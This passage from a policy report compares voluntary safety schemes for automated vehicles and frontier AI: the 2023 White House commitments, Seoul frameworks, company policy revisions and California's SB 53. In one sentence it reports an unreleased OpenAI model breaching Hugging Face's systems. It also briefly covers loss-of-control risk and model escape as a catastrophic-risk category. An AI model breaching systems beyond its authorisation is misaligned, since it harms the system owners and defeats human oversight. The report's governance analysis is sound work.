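| Bill | Report the company would produce | Federal review | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 | Safety assessment certification | Could not delay testing or deployment | Passed the House |
| AV START, 2017 | Safety evaluation report | Could not delay testing or sale | Approved by a Senate committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Safety case | NHTSA may ask to see it | Forwarded by a House subcommittee |
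| BUILD America 250, truck provisions | Safety case | Left largely to the future standard | Approved by a House committee |

Neither 2026 bill has become law, and neither is likely to before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Committee leaders had hoped to add the SELF DRIVE bill to the transportation package, but they never reached agreement with Democrats. In August, the Eno Center thought any bill on automated passenger vehicles was unlikely to advance in this Congress.

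BUILD America 250 was repeatedly delayed. In July, the committee's chair did not expect a House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress then extended existing transportation programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). By November 6, the House had still not debated the bill and had fewer than 20 working days left (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*).

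Bills that have not passed expire when the Congress ends, but their text can be reintroduced. Democrats will control the House from January, and Rick Larsen, who is expected to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from BUILD America 250. That bill's truck provisions are therefore more likely to return than the SELF DRIVE bill's preemption clause, which every Democrat on the subcommittee opposed.

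### Officials who relied on the guidance

The best direct evidence for delay comes from NHTSA. In 2017 it urged states not to turn its recommendations into law. It cited the voluntary scheme when it declined in 2020 to make self-assessments mandatory, and again when it renewed the scheme in 2025.

Officials do not always make decisions for the reasons they give, however. The administration that wrote the 2017 guidance generally disliked new regulation, which could explain both the guidance and the absence of a rule. Without the guidance, the same officials might still have required nothing.

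The Biden administration is a partial test of whether the guidance delayed binding rules, because it was more willing to regulate. In 2021 it imposed mandatory crash reporting while the guidance was still in force, so the guidance did not prevent all binding rules. But the administration did not require self-assessments, and its most ambitious program, AV STEP, was also voluntary. It may have thought the voluntary assessments made a requirement unnecessary, or that they were not worth requiring.

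### Other causes of delay

The Vehicle Safety Act requires objective standards, so NHTSA cannot simply order companies to make their vehicles drive safely. It needs a test that gives the same result each time, even though a driving system may behave differently after small changes in traffic or software.

In March 2026, NHTSA told Congress that it was still developing ways to measure ADS safety (NHTSA, 2026). Its projects included track tests that blend real and virtual objects, simulation methods, and independent recorders to check what a vehicle encountered on the road. This is strong evidence that a driving standard would have been difficult to write in 2017, with or without guidance. But the government is partly responsible for that difficulty, because NHTSA could have collected useful data earlier by requiring companies to provide test results and mileage.

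Disputes over preemption and lawsuits blocked legislation in 2018, and preemption divided the subcommittee in 2026. Carney's opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) calls the lawyers who profit from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. The fight over arbitration lends some support to that explanation for AV START's failure. It does not explain NHTSA's inaction, because the agency could begin a rule without a vote in Congress.

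NHTSA is slow even when Congress orders it to act. By 2022, it had completed six of 22 rules that Congress required between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). As of its latest report to Congress, it had completed 38 of 57 rules required by transportation laws since 2012. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. No statute required a driving standard for automated vehicles, so any such standard had to compete with rules that were already overdue.

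The backlog may partly reflect a choice of priorities. Sidley found that fifteen of the rulemakings on the 2026 agenda of NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator concern automated vehicles, and many would remove or adapt requirements for equipment such as mirrors and sun visors. NHTSA evidently has some capacity to write rules on automated vehicles, but has used much of it to remove obstacles to deployment. A presidential order reinforces this preference by requiring agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

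### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Some other governments passed binding laws earlier. Germany allowed level 3 driving by statute in 2017 and level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas in 2021. The European Union adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The act sets a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers and criminal penalties for giving false safety information. The British government planned to bring the main scheme into force only in 2027.

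Britain is the most useful comparison because it also began with voluntary guidance. It published a code of practice for road trials in 2015 and later asked companies to write safety cases for their trials and publish a version of each. In 2018, ministers ordered a legal review that led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Voluntary guidance can therefore coexist with work on binding rules, although nobody can tell whether Britain would have legislated sooner without its code.

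The European examples also show that the lack of metrics was a smaller obstacle than NHTSA's position implies, at least for governments willing to let officials use judgment. European authorities can examine a company's safety evidence when deciding whether to approve a vehicle, whereas self-certification in the United States requires a more exact test.

The approval system also affects whether companies want new laws. In Europe, a manufacturer generally needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle, so it has reason to ask for a law that allows automated driving. An American company can deploy automated cars without a new federal law if they keep ordinary controls, so it has less reason to seek one. This difference predates the guidance by half a century and probably explains more of the gap in binding rules between the United States and Europe than the guidance does.

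### How much delay the guidance could have caused

The evidence does not support the claim that voluntary guidance delayed a driving standard. In 2016, NHTSA's administrator said recent major safety rules had taken six to ten years. At that pace, work begun in September 2017 would have produced a standard between late 2023 and late 2027. The current target is January 2029, so the United States may have lost one to five years by not starting then. The missing tests, the backlog and the preferences of successive administrations could account for all of that time.

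The case that voluntary guidance delayed binding rules is stronger for mandatory safety reports. NHTSA could have required these reports without first developing a driving test, and it had said in 2016 that existing law allowed it to require at least some of them. When it refused to do so, it cited the voluntary scheme. The guidance probably made that refusal easier to defend, but it is uncertain whether it changed the decision, because the officials who refused also preferred voluntary measures.

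Some evidence suggests that the guidance prepared for legislation. The 2017 House bill borrowed NHTSA's assessment letter directly. The 2026 bill covers several subjects from the twelve safety elements, including the operational design domain, the response to objects and events, and the minimal risk condition. But the bill takes its main definitions from SAE International, which also supplied much of NHTSA's vocabulary, so its sponsors could have written a similar list without the self-assessments.

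## The 2023 White House AI commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies agreed to:

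1. test their models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a system to find dangerous behavior
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
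6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." They did not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same. A company could therefore argue that a foreign or state law had released it from a promise to the federal government.

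Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable. Taken literally, the wording did not commit a company to red-team a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments also covered companies behind the frontier.

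### Signatures and filed reports

NHTSA's request was open to any developer, but the White House recruited AI companies by invitation, so the number of signatories depended partly on whom it asked. xAI and the French developer Mistral are not among the sixteen, although both later signed the Seoul commitments. The list of signatories does not show whether a missing company refused or was never invited. There is also no AI equivalent of NHTSA's list of 59 developers from which to calculate a participation rate.

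A vehicle developer that publishes a self-assessment has done what NHTSA asked, while an AI company that signs the White House commitments has only promised to do something later. The sixteen signatures therefore show only that the companies were willing to make that promise.

The sixth commitment comes closest to a self-assessment because it calls for a public report on each significant new model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked what the signatories had published by the end of 2024. It credited five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) with reporting safety evaluations of severe risks, such as help with making weapons. That is 31%, compared with the 46% of vehicle developers that had filed self-assessments by October 2024. The AI figure reflects a stricter test, however, because NHTSA counted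 a vehicle report whatever it contained.

### How the study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the White House document. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores. They used only material the companies had published, and judged a company's flagship model when an indicator concerned a particular model.

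Two researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, but two people answering yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the items. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

Under the third commitment, for example, companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to stop employees from stealing model weights. The researchers simplified this into an indicator of whether the company had published evidence of an insider threat program covering its models or AI services.

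Anthropic passed because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider threat detection program. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses but also failed, because nothing it had published showed that it used the service to protect its own AI systems. Palantir passed by default, since the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

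The indicator is better evidence of disclosure than of security. OpenAI may well have had a program that it did not describe in public. Anthropic's pass shows only that it wrote about its program. Nobody inspected the program, and the test did not cover whether it was "robust".

### The results

Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

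| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 17% average for protecting model weights comes from the paper's abstract, which lists eleven companies, including Palantir, at zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, this was the weakest result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could help attackers. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

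The 92% for marking AI-generated content is misleadingly high. Half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, so the researchers gave them full marks by default. Without those points, the sixteen companies would have satisfied about half of the remaining indicators overall.

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list, and no company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. The vehicle self-assessments were similarly uneven.

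The companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information shared beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment, which at least gives outsiders specific claims to examine.

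### What the scores cannot show

Under this method, a company that kept a promise but published no evidence received the same zero as one that did nothing. Only the sixth commitment clearly called for regular public reports, so a company could score badly on most of the others without breaking them. The researchers defend their approach on the grounds that the companies made high-profile public promises and spoke in favor of transparency. Those are good reasons to want disclosure, but a low score is still weak evidence that a company broke a promise.

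On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting. Asking the companies directly let them describe unpublished work, but their answers were still self-reported.

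Neither approach shows what the commitments changed. The researchers' automated search went back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and about 18 months before Apple did, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they also included the largest and most safety-focused developers, which might have scored well without signing anything.

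The White House could easily have established a baseline in 2023 by asking each company to list its current practices when it signed and to report any changes later. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for future commitments, with a public report after six months that explains what the company did and whether it would have done so without the commitment.

### The executive order and its repeal

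The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, about three months after the first companies made their commitments. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to require developers to give the government their safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

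President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note, so they outlasted the first federal attempt to make part of them mandatory. But their survival is little evidence of their strength. The commitments were the companies' own, so the new president had no order to revoke, and he lost nothing by leaving them alone. NHTSA's self-assessment survived for much the same reason.

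### Government testing of AI models

The Biden administration also created the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before and after release. In Wang and colleagues' study, any company that scored a point for sharing information with the government did so only because of these agreements.

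The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the testing. It renegotiated the two agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, the center added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

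This is much closer to verification than anything in the vehicle scheme, because CAISI's staff could run the model themselves and compare the results with the company's account. But the tests focus on national security, so they cannot show whether a company kept its promises on insider threats, children or privacy. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests a company could release a model despite a bad result.

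The public can no longer see much of this work. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' ability to hack the same month. It still had not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government can reasonably keep a dangerous hacking technique secret without hiding the whole framework.

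By November, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let politics influence its findings, while others thought it might bring the center more attention and money.

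The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with NHTSA's crash tests, in which government researchers run cars into walls and publish the results. The contrast is fair for crash protection, but it makes NHTSA's testing of automated driving look stronger than it is, since the government has arguably tested frontier AI models more directly before release than it has tested robotaxis.

### The 2026 accord

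The Trump administration obtained its own voluntary promises on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the audits would be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

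The largest gap in the 2023 commitments was the lack of a mechanism for checking whether companies kept them. External audits could fill that gap, but their effectiveness depends largely on who chooses the auditors, what they may inspect and whether they may publish unfavorable findings. Trump described the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

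Companies may also become more cautious about making such promises. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised them in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments matched what they told Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice suggests that a voluntary promise can create legal risk even if it carries no penalty of its own. That risk might make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

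### Comparison with the vehicle record

The 2023 commitments most resemble the vehicle self-assessments in verification and durability. Neither NHTSA nor the White House set up a process for checking what companies said, and both schemes survived new presidents largely because they required so little to maintain. The testing agreements are a partial exception on both counts, because they gave the government independent evidence about some models, and their survival under Trump is stronger evidence of durability since testing takes staff and money. The disclosures were also similar in depth. They varied widely between companies, and outsiders could test few of them.

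Participation is harder to compare because signing the commitments required far less work than writing a safety self-assessment. All the leading American AI developers of 2023 signed, whereas most automated vehicle developers never filed a self-assessment.

The two schemes differed most in how officials related them to binding rules. NHTSA cited its voluntary scheme when it refused to require reports, whereas the Biden White House presented the AI commitments as preparation for regulation. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a national security think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding rules. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, a company executive said they would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Biden's order imposed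 a federal reporting duty within months, so the commitments evidently did not prevent one. That duty ended because a new president opposed the order, not because the companies had made voluntary commitments.

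## The 2024 Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Ten months after the first White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises. On May 21, 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, they announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories repeated the eight White House commitments in shorter form. They also promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be too much and what they would do if a model reached that level.

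### What the signatories promised

The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them
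- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out the process it would follow if a model reached one
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025

The promise to stop goes well beyond the vehicle scheme, because NHTSA never asked developers to name a test result that would make them keep a vehicle off the road.

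Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate", but it could still set a threshold so high that it would never have to stop. Companies can also change their approach later, as long as they publish their reasons.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count comes from an updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

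METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised in February 2026 or later) names the same six.

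The 60% of signatories that had published frameworks is higher than the 46% of vehicle developers that had filed self-assessments after seven years, but the AI figure covers only companies that had promised to publish, while the vehicle figure covers all known developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, neither signed nor published. Including them would lower the AI figure to 55%. All three Chinese signatories were among the six signatories that had published nothing, so no Chinese company had a framework on METR's list.

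The deadline and the public list of signatories probably helped, because anyone could see who was late. NHTSA set no deadline and had no list of signatories. But earlier work deserves some of the credit. Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed before the Seoul summit.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a model of risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores.

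Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
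| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The researchers considered analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension, although the median for identifying risks was slightly lower. Analysis includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, which means specifying both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

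Companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and their median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and describe their benchmark as aspirational. The field's youth is a good excuse for not estimating the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, but a weaker one for poor governance, because companies can copy ordinary practices from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and Uber's self-driving group similarly had no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash.

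The ranking has its own limits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, and Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the work on the benchmark. Like the scores for the White House commitments, its scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignored.

### A clause that no company could break

xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Suppose one of its models began helping users attack power stations and xAI left it running. The company would not have broken this clause, because "may" only gives it permission to act. It could also reply that it considered the risk justifiable. If it shut the model down, it would have kept to the clause too.

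No conduct would count as a breach, so even an auditor with complete access to xAI's records could not find one. BMW's claim to be running "numerous" validation studies was also vague, but an auditor could at least have counted the studies from BMW's records.

Some clauses are easier to check. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes progress as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. People could argue about whether two models are that far apart, but an auditor would know what evidence to request.

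In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. The Seoul promise covered both, but only six frameworks did (those from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). METR counted xAI among the nine with deployment conditions, so the count reflects whether a company wrote such a clause, not how firmly it bound itself.

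### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the new version allowed OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update.

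OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". That is a reasonable argument for judging a model together with its safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a rival's release should matter.

The usual argument for such a clause is that another dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Anthropic's framework at the time had a comparable provision. The argument may hold for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

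### Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 revisions

Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of potential thieves that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, had to protect against. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

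Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for some models, though it called the change a minor revision.

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had originally written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment.

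Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not consider "hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

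The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changes by publishing its reasons at length. But it weakened its commitment to the most demanding Seoul promise, to stop if it could not control the risks. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, a freedom any company has without a framework.

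In return, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, and the safeguards in place. Outsiders will probably learn more about its models under the new policy, but they have less basis for predicting when the company would stop.

### When a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026, when the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

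OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards.

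OpenAI's pause is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect a company's decisions, because pausing a training run is expensive. But the Hugging Face breach might have led to a pause anyway, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it stopped and for how long.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, saying that models were now approaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. Experience with a real model may well improve rules written three years earlier. But a company has an obvious incentive to loosen a limit when its own model is approaching it.

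### Missing and late safety reports

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a public document describing a model's tests and limitations. Stelling and colleagues point out that it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

An earlier draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline, omitted the thresholds. The sequence looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't prove that the company removed them because of Grok 4.

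Anthropic disclosed a much smaller lapse in October 2024. It had promised to test its models every three months and had finished one round three days late. It said that the extra time had let its staff improve the tests and that the risk was minimal. It also admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. This omission matters more than the delay because tests without those techniques can make a model look safer than it is.

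Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The three-day delay was easy to identify because the deadline was precise, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would have set no date to miss. Even so, outsiders learned of the delay only because Anthropic reported it.

### Who can check the companies

The Seoul signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models and check that the companies follow their own frameworks. A company could meet this commitment by writing that outsiders do neither.

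The voluntary government tests described earlier do not show whether a developer followed its own framework when deciding to release a model, and companies promise few other outside checks in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside checks on the security of their models, and neither scored above 25%. Only OpenAI and G42 described outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it to their own discretion. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. By contrast, the NTSB could publish its criticisms of Uber without the company's agreement.

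Anthropic's 2026 policy has the most detailed arrangement for outside review. In certain circumstances, expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest must examine the company's risk reports, with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment. When Anthropic introduced the policy in February, none of its models required such a review yet, but the company was running pilots.

Anthropic selects the reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect members of the company's board, has had the power to approve the selection and request a review. This reduces management's control, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

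The reviewers' access is also limited. Anthropic promised them all or nearly all of the risk report, but not the test records they would need to verify its factual claims.

### The proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, presents these limits as a way to keep people in control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the companies could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

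OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability, *p*, to each word or word fragment that could come next. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p* for the words that actually follow, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. If a model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

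Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress and praises OpenAI for publishing its figures despite the competitive disadvantage. Companies that adopted a numerical limit would have less room to argue about whether a model had crossed it than Anthropic had with its biological threshold.

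Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

These objections are connected. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable without changing the measured loss. It might also withhold some kinds of text from pretraining and teach the model that material afterward.

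Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the same would hold, especially since a cap would encourage companies to put more effort into other methods.

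A better measure would not solve the problem of enforcement. Constantin noted that OpenAI had not specified the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which addresses the competition that Anthropic cited when it dropped its commitment to pause. But the limit would protect a cautious company only if its rivals obeyed it too, and without an outside check the company would have to trust the figures they reported.

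## From AI pledges to binding disclosure laws

A company that signed the Seoul commitments could publish a weak safety framework, or none, without breaking any law. California ended that freedom for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the country's first legislation on frontier AI safety.

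In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature found that the major developers had made voluntary frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some developers did not report enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. Lawmakers thus required a document that companies had already been producing voluntarily, because voluntary reporting had left gaps.

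### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving work out of the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

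Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

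The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company, but the company decides what to write about each.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, listing basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company covered by the law can therefore no longer release a model without any report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

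A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

### Which incidents companies must report

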